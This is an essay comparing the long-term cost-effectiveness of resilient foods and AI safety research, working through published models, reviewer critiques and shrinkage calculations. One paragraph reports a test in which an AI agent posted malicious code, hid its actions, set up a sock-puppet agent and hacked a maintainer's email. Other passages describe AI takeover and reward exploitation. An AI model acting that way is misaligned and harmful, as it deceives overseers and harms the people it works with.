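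|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar now | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
| Average over the whole program | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| The last dollar of the program | 6 | 84% | 3 or 4 | 93% |

The rows differ because the model assumes logarithmic returns, so the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. The field had spent less than $1 million when the paper appeared. If the total rises from $1 million to $100 million, the first dollar is worth about 21 times as much as the average dollar, and the last is worth about a fifth as much as the average. Much of the advantage in the first row therefore comes from comparing an almost unfunded field with one that has spent $3 billion.

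The two versions show why the authors trust the chance that resilient foods are better more than the ratio of means. The middle of the expert version's interval is more than twice that of the survey version's, so Sandberg's typical estimate is more favorable to resilient foods. But the survey version has the higher ratio of means because it assigns more probability to extremely good results.

The published ratios also don't match the published intervals. Lognormal distributions fitted to the intervals give a ratio of about 200 for the survey version, compared with the published 20, and about 100 for the expert version, compared with the published 10. Multiplying the average inputs gives similarly high ratios. Both versions use the same AI safety estimate, so the most likely explanation is that the simulated mean of that estimate was about ten times as high as its interval suggests.

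The assumed number of safety researchers may be responsible. It follows a normal distribution with a 90 percent interval from 90 to 1,000, so about 2 percent of cases fall below zero and some fall just above it. Because the model divides by this number, an additional researcher could appear enormously valuable in the few cases where there are hardly any. Those cases would raise the mean without noticeably widening the interval. In any case, the intervals are only a rough guide to the means.

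### Doubts about the inputs

ALLFED sent its survey to 32 researchers and received eight replies. Four came from people affiliated with ALLFED, and two of the eight respondents had co-written the paper. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that such people might exaggerate both the damage from nuclear war and the benefits of resilient foods. The survey's wording could have had the same effect, since ALLFED asked how much a war would reduce humanity's potential and how much preparation would help, without suggesting that either effect might be zero or negative.

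To test the result, the authors set the most important inputs to the pessimistic ends of their 90 percent intervals until AI safety had the higher mean. For the next dollar, they had to change three inputs in the survey version and five in the expert version. If the three inputs were independent, the chance that all of them are at least that bad would be 1 in 8,000. But two of the three come from the same eight people, who could easily have been too optimistic about both.

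They consider uncertainty outside the model more important than anything inside it. Nobody knows how to predict the effects of an action over thousands or millions of years, and the model leaves out the possibility that either program does harm. It also treats nuclear war and AI as independent, although a war could delay advanced AI or prevent anyone from building it. For these reasons, the authors say their overall confidence is well below the percentages in the table.

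In May 2023 The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published three reviews of the paper. Taylor (2023) summarizes the ratings in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*. Alex Bates, who specializes in cost-effectiveness analysis, gave the paper 40 out of 100 overall. Anca Hanea, an expert on eliciting probabilities from specialists, gave it 80, and the political scientist Scott Janzwood gave it 65. Janzwood said he was not qualified to judge the methods and disclosed that Sandberg was a friend who had served on his dissertation committee.

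Bates made the most serious criticisms in the evaluations of Denkenberger and colleagues. He thought it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million of research could prevent about 40 percent of the damage from a full-scale nuclear war. The budget seemed to include nothing for spreading the knowledge or for raw materials, and the model seemed to assume that distribution networks would survive the war. In *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2023) agreed that the cost was probably too low and said they had since raised their estimate. They added that the cost covered only research and planning before a disaster.

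The effect of that concession depends on how much higher the cost is. If the program cost six times as much and achieved no more, the average dollar in the survey version would be about three times, instead of 20 times, as good as a dollar for AI safety. The last dollar would be about as good as one for AI safety. The next dollar could still be much better, but only if small sums are useful on their own.

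Bates doubted that they are. He argued that money spent on inventing a new food achieves nothing until the invention is complete, so it makes no sense to value the first dollar separately. The authors replied that cheap early work, such as identifying the most promising foods, already improves the chance of success. Their reply seems right for planning and for informing governments, but less so for a food that needs a pilot factory before anyone can rely on it.

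He also asked why a 10 percent food shortfall would require charity. If resilient foods were cheap enough for poor people to buy when ordinary food became expensive, companies could expect large profits from developing them. This objection matters most for the survey version, which gets more than half its value from such shortfalls.

Bates also objected that the paper compares resilient foods with AI safety instead of with doing nothing. A mediocre program can look excellent next to a bad one. The authors responded with an outside benchmark, the return that the foundation Open Philanthropy expected from the last dollar it would spend, and calculated that resilient foods were about 10,000 times as cost-effective. This avoids a weak comparison, but the figure depends on the same survey and cost estimate that Bates disputed.

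Bates warned that ranking programs by their chance of being better can favor poor but very uncertain ones. He suggested SUCRA, a statistic that averages a program's chances of reaching each rank or better. With only two programs, SUCRA equals the chance of being better. The problem he describes arises when a funder compares many programs.

Hanea (2023), in *Evaluation 2 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes"*, asked why the authors had not tested other model structures and whether some hidden factor might affect both AI and nuclear risk. The authors agreed that the two risks interact in many ways, for instance if militaries use AI in nuclear command systems, but said modeling this was beyond the paper's scope. Janzwood (2023), in *Evaluation 3 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes"*, worried that policymakers would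 mistake a figure such as 84 percent for the result of repeated trials. He suggested adding verbal descriptions such as "very confident".

### Preparing for a world without electricity

The companion paper, *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021), applies the method to disasters that could shut down industry. An extreme solar storm, nuclear weapons exploded high in the atmosphere, a coordinated cyberattack or a severe pandemic could disable electric grids over a large area. Without electricity there would soon be no fuel or fertilizer, and most people would have no way to get food.

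Protecting the world's grids against solar storms and high-altitude explosions would cost around $100 billion. A proposed backup plan would cost $30 million to $50 million. Of that, $5 million would pay for a radio network with 4,000 receivers and ten large stations that can transmit across oceans. The network would put 80 percent of the world's population within a day's journey of a receiver. The rest would pay for response plans and for tests of instructions on how to make simple farm tools, treat water and farm without machines.

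Model 1 uses Denkenberger's figures and a poll of the audience at a 2018 effective altruism conference, taken after a presentation on the subject. Sandberg supplied the inputs for model 2. The inputs differed most on how much of the long-term damage from a global loss of industry the plan would prevent. The poll implied an average of 40 percent, while Sandberg estimated 3 percent.

| Money for the backup plan | Model 1: ratio of means to AI safety | Model 1: chance of being better | Model 2: ratio of means to AI safety | Model 2: chance of being better |
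|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar now | 5,000 | over 99% | 20 | 99% |
| Average over the whole program | 100 | 95% | 0.2 | 76% |
| The last dollar of the program | 20 | 88% | 0.05 | 50% |

The paper summarizes the last row as 50 to 88 percent confidence at about $40 million. The two models' mean values per dollar differ by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, a much larger gap than between the two versions of the resilient-food model. Part of this gap comes from the greater uncertainty in model 1, whose 90 percent interval spans a factor of 8,000, compared with 80 in model 2.

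In model 2, the average dollar spent on the backup plan has a 76 percent chance of being better than a dollar spent on AI safety, but its mean value is only a fifth as large. The authors attribute this mismatch to the backup plan's narrower distribution.

That disagreement may depend on the same few extreme cases as in the later paper. Lognormal distributions fitted to the printed intervals give the backup plan a mean about 1.6 times that of AI safety, rather than the published one-fifth. In all four comparisons, two in each paper, the published ratio is roughly a tenth of the ratio calculated from the intervals.

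Neither paper argues that society should spend more on disaster preparation than on AI safety overall. According to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *New Paper on Artificial Intelligence, Solar Storms and Pandemics*, AI safety should get more money in total, but preparing for electricity catastrophes is generally more cost-effective now because so few people work on it. The authors also told The Unjournal that they wanted to attract new money to resilient foods, not redirect it from AI safety.

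### Inputs that are out of date

The 2022 paper puts funding for AI safety at about $10 million a year. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* now puts the combined giving of the field's main philanthropic funders at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The authors used the old figure to argue that resilient foods should receive more than AI safety in the near term, since they wanted to spend most of the $100 million within a few years. The figure does not affect their calculation of value per dollar. At the current level of AI safety funding, the same plan would no longer give resilient foods more than AI safety.

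The $3 billion and the 500 researchers do affect the calculation. They describe the field as the authors expected it to be when dangerous AI arrives, not as it was in 2022. At $300 million a year, philanthropists alone would spend $3 billion in ten years, and AI companies also pay for safety research. If the field grows to 5,000 researchers and doubling their work would still avert 3 percent of the bad outcomes, one more researcher would achieve a tenth as much as the paper assumes, which would favor resilient foods.

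The paper's average estimate of AI risk is about 5 percent. Replacing it with the 25 percent given by the "concerned" experts whom Lohn cites would make AI safety almost five times as valuable. With both changes, the survey version's average ratio would rise from 20 to about 40. More researchers may also mean the remaining problems are harder, or that new people have better tools, but the model has no input for either.

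If advanced AI arrives sooner than the authors expected, resilient foods lose value. The authors assume that advanced AI would either destroy humanity or provide technology that makes a food catastrophe much easier to survive, so either way preparing for one would no longer help. If advanced AI arrived in ten years, a food program designed to stay useful for 20 would have only about half its estimated value.

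The figures for the next dollar are also too high now, because resilient foods have received more funding. A team at Penn State University alone received about $3 million from Open Philanthropy. If total spending has risen from $1 million to $4 million, logarithmic returns reduce the ratios from 400 to 100 and from 100 to 25. Any spending beyond that reduces them further.

### Later estimates by other people

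In 2022 Marie Buhl spent 15 to 20 hours estimating the value of large trials of resilient foods, including some time revising the work after comments from ALLFED. Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun* estimates that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points through these trials would cost about $260 million, with a rough 70 percent interval of $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. By Buhl's comparison, ALLFED's own estimates are about 100 times as optimistic.

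Most of the gap comes from different estimates of the lasting damage from a nuclear war. In the survey version, a full-scale war destroys between 1 and 90 percent of humanity's future value, while Buhl put the chance that such a war leads to an existential catastrophe at 0.12 to 2 percent. She also left out 10 percent food shortfalls because she expected them to add very little, and she thought ALLFED was two to five times as optimistic as she was about how much such a project could help. She based her figures for the project's success on intuition. In her model, trials have a 15 to 60 percent chance of getting governments or philanthropists to adopt strong plans, and those plans would remove 5 to 30 percent of the risk from nuclear winter.

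Multiplying the midpoints of Buhl's ranges gives a cost of about $50 million per 0.01 percentage points of risk reduced, a fifth of her published figure. Her model may have averaged the cost per unit of risk reduced instead of the risk reduced per dollar, which makes an uncertain program look more expensive.

A later comment on Buhl's post allows for the possibility of harm. It estimates that preventing all food shocks from lost sunlight between 2024 and 2100 would raise the future's value by 0.38 percent on average, with a 90 percent interval from −0.74 to 2.0 percent. It also estimates that in 59 of 145 countries, preventing the shock in that country alone would do harm on average, because it would increase the global influence of countries with poor social and economic conditions. Few people would accept that reasoning without much better evidence, but an analyst who allows for negative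 effects can doubt even whether prevention does good or harm. Neither of the published papers raises that doubt.

*Introducing Impact List* describes a ranking of 73 wealthy philanthropists by the number of lives their donations are expected to save. Its 2026 estimates include the long-term value of resilient foods. They start from Buhl's result and assume that a donation to an existing organization reduces risk a third as much per dollar. ALLFED disputes this reduction, arguing that a field with so little money should have better opportunities than Buhl's large project. ALLFED also says it now plans cheaper trials, such as growing crops in simulated nuclear winter conditions.

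The next table gives these estimates in a common unit, the cost of preserving one millionth of humanity's future value. The figures for the 2022 paper are the midpoints of its intervals on a logarithmic scale.

| Estimate | Resilient foods | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Survey version, 2022 | $16,000 | $2.2 million |
| Expert version, 2022 | $6,500 | $2.2 million |
| Buhl, 2022 | $2.6 million | – |
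| Impact List, 2026 | $7.8 million | $1.2 million |

The estimates for AI safety differ by less than a factor of two, while those for resilient foods differ by a factor of about 1,200. With Buhl's estimate, resilient foods are about as cost-effective as AI safety is in the 2022 paper. With Impact List's figures, AI safety is more than six times as cost-effective as resilient foods. Impact List's figure for resilient foods is not independent of Buhl's, so the table contains only one outside estimate of their value, which took less than a week to produce.

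## How skepticism changes the comparison of resilience with alignment

A funder who shares Karnofsky's doubts would shrink the published estimates for resilient foods and AI safety before comparing them. The calculation below illustrates this for the average dollar spent on the resilient-food program, but it is not a published result. The intervals come from Denkenberger and colleagues. The prior is an assumption, and later steps vary it to test how much the result depends on it.

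### One prior for both programs

The unit is millionths of humanity's future value preserved per million dollars. Each median is the geometric mean of the interval's ends, and each standard deviation is the interval's width in orders of magnitude divided by 3.29.

| Estimate | 90% interval | Median | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilient foods, survey version | 2 to 2,000 | 63 | 0.91 |
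| Resilient foods, expert version | 30 to 800 | 155 | 0.43 |
| AI safety | 0.02 to 10 | 0.45 | 0.82 |

The calculation treats the full width of each interval as estimate error. Both programs get the same lognormal prior, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, so nine programs in ten have true values within a range that spans a factor of 44. Its median is 5.3, midway on a logarithmic scale between the survey version's 63 and AI safety's 0.45. The shrinkage weight is

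w = 0.5² ÷ (0.5² + error²),

where the error is the standard deviation in the last column. This gives 0.23 for the survey version, 0.57 for the expert version and 0.27 for AI safety. The final medians are then

- survey version: 5.3 × (63 ÷ 5.3)^0.23 = 9.4
- expert version: 5.3 × (155 ÷ 5.3)^0.57 = 36
- AI safety: 5.3 × (0.45 ÷ 5.3)^0.27 = 2.7

Shrinking the estimates toward the prior cuts the lead of resilient foods over AI safety from a factor of about 140 to 3.5 in the survey version, and from about 350 to 13 in the expert version. In the survey version, both estimates end up about a quarter as far from the prior as they started, so the gap between them falls from 2.15 orders of magnitude to 0.54. The estimate for foods falls, while the estimate for AI safety rises sixfold because it started below the prior median.

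The lead depends more on the spread of the prior than on its center. If the true values had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, foods would lead by a factor of 17 in the survey version and 75 in the expert version. With a standard deviation of a quarter of an order of magnitude, they would lead by factors of only 1.5 and 2.9. Lowering the prior median tenfold would leave the survey version's lead almost unchanged at 3.2 but double the expert version's to 27, because the prior gets less weight in the expert estimate for foods than in the estimate for AI safety.

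### A higher prior for AI safety

A shared prior assumes that the funder has no reason, before seeing any estimate, to expect more from one program than from the other. Many researchers who study existential risk would disagree, because they consider AI the largest threat. Suppose the funder gives AI safety a prior median ten times that of resilient foods (17 versus 1.7) and keeps both spreads at half an order of magnitude. The final median for AI safety then rises to 6.3, while the final median for resilient foods falls to 3.9 in the survey version and 22 in the expert version.

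The next table shows which program has the higher median. The percentages are the chances that foods are the better use of money, given each prior.

| Prior | Survey version | Expert version |
|---|---|---|
| None | Foods by 140 | Foods by 350 |
| Shared | Foods by 3.5 (81%) | Foods by 13 (98%) |
| AI safety's median ten times higher | AI safety by 1.6 (37%) | Foods by 3.5 (85%) |

Ranking by means gives the same order, with similar ratios. In the survey version, AI safety would match resilience if its prior median were about five times higher. In the expert version, the prior median would have to be about 90 times higher.

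The reversal is only as credible as the tenfold difference in priors that causes it. Even if AI is the greater danger, another dollar might do more good in resilience, because far more people already work on AI. A funder who thinks neglected fields offer better opportunities could reasonably give resilience the higher prior. The reversal also depends on the priors being narrow. If their standard deviation were an order of magnitude, resilient foods would still lead by a factor of about six in the survey version. Choosing the priors is the reference-class problem again, with only two programs and no record of results to settle it.

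### Whether the expert version deserves its narrow interval

The expert version keeps more of its lead because its interval is narrow. If its error were as large as the survey version's, its lead under the shared prior would be 4.3 instead of 13, and AI safety would be slightly ahead under the separate priors. A narrow interval should get more weight only if the person who gave it knew more.

There is little sign of that here. Sandberg put the share of humanity's future lost in a full-scale nuclear war at 5 to 10 percent, while the survey's interval ran from 1 to 90 percent. For a 10 percent food shortfall, the top of Sandberg's range was 0.1 percent, and the survey's average was 13 percent. At least one of these sources must be badly wrong. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have exaggerated the damage, partly because half of the respondents were affiliated with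 ALLFED, but this doesn't show that Sandberg's much narrower ranges are right. Bates, the cost-effectiveness analyst who reviewed the paper, called Sandberg's version effectively a survey of one person and suspected that he had seen the survey version's results. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that they had not shown him its inputs, which removes one source of bias but doesn't make one person's range more accurate.

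The only outside estimate of the value of resilient foods was 0.38 in these units, about 1/80 of the lower end of the expert version's interval and 1/5 of the lower end of the survey version's. It was very rough, with a 70 percent interval spanning a factor of more than 1,000. Adding it as another independent measurement would lower the leads under the shared prior only from 3.5 to 2.7 and from 13 to 11. The expert version changes little, even though its estimate and the outside one differ by a factor of 400, because the formula uses Sandberg's own judgment of how uncertain the figures are.

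The likely biases in the survey make it hard to believe that the inputs already reflected all the relevant doubts. If they did, shrinking the result would be the opposite mistake, because it would count those doubts twice.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. But advocates of resilient foods built the resilience half of the model, and the AI half came mostly from other people. An optimistic bias would therefore probably favor foods. Two of the four authors had also published on AI safety, which may have reduced the bias but doesn't remove it. If the estimate for foods is ten times too high, correcting it before shrinkage lowers the lead under the shared prior to 2.0 in the survey version and 3.6 in the expert version.

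Errors that affected both halves of the comparison equally, such as a wrong figure for the total value of the future, which is the unit for both, would cancel. Most other errors aren't shared. One half is an estimate of the value of a whole program and the other is an estimate of the value of one more researcher, and Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that biases in such different models can't be expected to cancel.

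A lognormal distribution also can't represent a substantial chance that a program achieves nothing. Work on resilient foods could achieve nothing if there were a sudden AI takeover. In a November lecture reported in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth, and anyone who tries to stop them is as powerless as a private citizen fighting the US military. A plan for growing seaweed after a nuclear war would neither prevent this nor help people regain control.

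If there is a 60 percent chance that advanced AI makes the food program irrelevant before it is needed, the program's median value would be zero, but its mean would fall by only 60 percent. Under the shared prior, the survey version's mean would drop from 15.7 to 6.3, still above AI safety's 4.4. A funder who ranks by medians would therefore switch to AI safety, while one who ranks by expected value would not.

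With very short timelines, the means could reverse too. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. If the same chance applied every year, a food program would stay useful for an average of about 2.5 years, instead of the 20 years in the survey version or the 75 in the expert version. Even with the shared prior, AI safety's mean would then be more than twice that of foods in both versions, reversing a lead for foods of up to thirteenfold. The constant rate is a simplification, because Christiano gave no figure for later years, and a new safety researcher would also have much less time to contribute.

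### How much alignment research can achieve

A higher risk from AI makes alignment research more valuable only if the research can reduce the risk. The model gives a range of 0.1 to 10 percent for the share of bad outcomes that doubling the work would prevent, so the effect of the research is very uncertain. Recent evidence shows that the problem is unsolved, but we can infer much less from it about what additional research would achieve.

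*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute that Christiano discussed in the lectures. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a task. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent tried to hide its actions, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to support its request, and hacked the maintainer's email. Christiano and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argued that training on human ratings is only a temporary fix, because it rewards giving answers that people like rather than pursuing the goals they intended.

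Christiano expects better grading and fixes for systems that exploit flaws in their training to help for the next few generations of models. But he told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The main hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report an early test of a related ability, in which AI agents did open-ended AI research and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They also see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Alignment includes both kinds of problem, so steady progress on the easily checked ones might not carry over to the open-ended ones.

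In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with present methods, and they call for an aggressive policy response. Someone who accepts this view would worry more about AI than Denkenberger and colleagues do, but might still prefer to fund political work over alignment research. Christiano, too, wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

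None of this gives a figure for what doubling the research would achieve. If no approach is likely to work alone, another researcher might help a great deal by improving one approach or combining several, or might achieve nothing because all the approaches share the same flaw. The following table shows how the survey version would change if we knew that figure exactly.

| Bad outcomes that doubling the research prevents | Shared prior | AI safety's prior median ten times higher |
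|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Foods by 15 | Foods by 3.4 |
| 10% | Foods by 1.9 | AI safety by 2.4 |

With the separate priors, this single input can decide which program comes first.

### Five perspectives and their weight

Cluster thinking also uses evidence that the formula leaves out. Under the cap that Karnofsky described for GiveWell, a lead of 140 in a shaky model counts for no more than a lead of 3.5.

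Neglectedness favors resilient foods, because spending on them remains tiny compared with spending on AI safety. Denkenberger and colleagues argue that companies making protein from gas and agencies that prepare for disasters don't plan for global catastrophes, so additional money would pay for work that nobody else would do. For example, researchers could plan how to convert fish feed factories to produce human food. But low spending can also mean other funders looked at the idea and weren't convinced.

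Foods also come out ahead when counting only benefits to people alive now, which requires no guesses about the distant future. An earlier study that Denkenberger co-wrote put the cost of saving one expected life at $0.20 to $400, counting only food shortfalls of 10 percent. The range for AI safety is $16 to $12,000, and the paper quotes $900 to $7,000 for GiveWell's global health programs. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about $9, $440 and $2,500. Christiano puts takeover risk closer to 10 percent than 1 percent in the next year alone, well above the paper's 5.4 percent for a century. Even so, doubling the AI risk would only halve the cost per life for AI safety, and foods would still be about 25 times cheaper. The estimate for foods is the weak point because it assumes that a 10 percent shortfall would kill about 500 million people and that preparation would save many of them.

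Track record and feedback don't clearly favor either program. Engineers can measure how much food a pilot factory produces and what it costs, and alignment researchers can study failures such as the one with the GitHub maintainer. But nobody can yet test a food plan in a nuclear winter or an alignment method on a superintelligence. Judgments of past work on foods also vary widely. In the survey, researchers estimated on average that ALLFED's work had already reduced the lasting damage from a nuclear war by 4 percent, for less than $1 million, while Sandberg's estimate was 0.4 percent.

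Experts disagree about how much to emphasize alignment relative to resilience. According to Field, Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and Hinton believes nobody knows how to control superintelligence. Kapoor and colleagues expect human and organizational change to set the pace of AI's effects. They want a broad set of defenses, of which alignment is only one part, and they call resilience the most neglected part. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly complains that people discuss aligning AI in detail but pay little attention to preparing society for it.

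These experts are not neutral, since Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and Kapoor and his colleagues were announcing a new organization that will study resilience. They also use "resilience" to mean helping society withstand the effects of AI, rather than backup food. The plans in the OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* include protective equipment, indoor air cleaning, medical countermeasures and better cybersecurity for organizations with few resources. Such measures could block some of the ways AI might cause a catastrophe, while backup food mainly helps after a different catastrophe. An argument for resilience to AI is therefore weak evidence for backup food, and growing budgets for resilience to AI would not make backup food less neglected.

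| Perspective | Verdict | Sturdiness |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit models, after shrinkage | Usually foods | Low: the prior and the timing of advanced AI can reverse the result |
| Neglectedness | Foods | Moderate: the difference in spending is large and observable, but not its cause |
| Benefits to people alive now | Foods | Low to moderate: no guesses about the distant future, but much of the evidence comes from the same researchers |
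| Track record and feedback | Neither | Low: only intermediate steps can be tested |
| Expert opinion | AI is urgent, but experts differ on the remedy | Low to moderate: many experts are worried, but few compare these two uses of money |

A simple count of the rows favors foods, but the first three overlap. The models already include neglectedness through the assumption that each additional dollar achieves less, and they share authors with the estimate of lives saved. A cautious cluster thinker might give the three rows little more weight than a single row. That would still support spending some money on foods, because neglectedness matters most for the first few million dollars, but it would not justify moving a large part of the AI safety budget to them.

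### Splitting the money or paying for better estimates

The main reason to split the money is diminishing returns, not uncertainty about which program is better. A donor with $10,000 would do best on average by choosing the program with the higher expected value for the next dollar, but a funder with $100 million could exhaust the best opportunities in resilient foods.

The second column below shows how much the world could spend on resilient foods in total before the next dollar did more good in AI safety. The calculation uses means after shrinkage. Like the paper, it assumes logarithmic returns, starting spending of $1 million, and a program cost of $100 million in the survey version and $40 million in the expert version. AI safety is a so much larger field that its returns would hardly change.

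| Version and prior | Total spending on foods before AI safety is better | Share of the budget that perfect estimates would be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, shared prior | $76 million | 6% |
| Survey, separate priors | $14 million | 21% |
| Expert, shared prior | $116 million | 0.3% |
| Expert, separate priors | $31 million | 7% |

In the survey version with separate priors, the average dollar does more good in AI safety, but the first $14 million is still better spent on foods. If Bates is right that small sums achieve nothing on their own, however, the funder has to compare whole programs, and AI safety should get everything. Short timelines would also shrink the budget for foods. At the one-in-three yearly chance of superintelligence, every figure in the second column would fall below $10 million.

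Denkenberger and colleagues suggest two ways to fund resilient foods without taking money from AI safety. Donors who care about disaster relief could pay for resilient foods because they might save lives in ordinary food crises. Governments could also agree to repay donors part of the money that the preparation saves governments in a catastrophe, and the donors could then put that money into AI safety. The second idea depends on a government honoring the agreement during what would be the worst famine in history.

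The last column of the table shows the largest share of its budget that a funder should pay to learn both true values before choosing one program for all its money. The information is most valuable in the survey version with separate priors, where the two programs are closest, and almost worthless in the expert version with the shared prior, where it would rarely change the choice. No study could provide perfect estimates, so a real one would be worth less. These figures also assume that the funder knows which prior to use. A funder who is unsure has more to gain from research that would help it choose a prior.

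Better estimates help most when they address the largest errors. A pilot factory would show what it costs to develop a food, but the 90 percent interval for the program's cost spans only a factor of seven in the survey version. Eliminating that uncertainty would reduce the variance of the estimate's error, measured on a logarithmic scale, by about 8 percent. The survey version is most sensitive to how much lasting damage a 10 percent food shortfall would do. Its interval for that damage runs from 0.03 to 40 percent. A larger survey that excluded people affiliated with ALLFED could at least show whether independent experts give such high figures. For AI, it would be most useful to estimate how much additional alignment research would reduce the risk.

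Waiting for answers reduces the expected benefit of preparing. In the survey version, preparing one year earlier preserves an average of 0.2 percent of humanity's future value, about a twentieth of what the whole program achieves. In the expert version, the gain is 0.008 percent. A funder can avoid most of this loss by starting with work that is useful now and also improves the estimates, such as response plans and small trials. Denkenberger and colleagues similarly suggest spending some money on resilient foods to find out whether more is justified. That is easier to defend than spending the full $100 million, because the funder doesn't have to believe that resilience has a 140-fold or even a 3.5-fold lead. But the funder should decide beforehand which results would lead it to stop, since a successful trial of one food would provide little evidence about the lasting damage from a war or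 how soon advanced AI will arrive.
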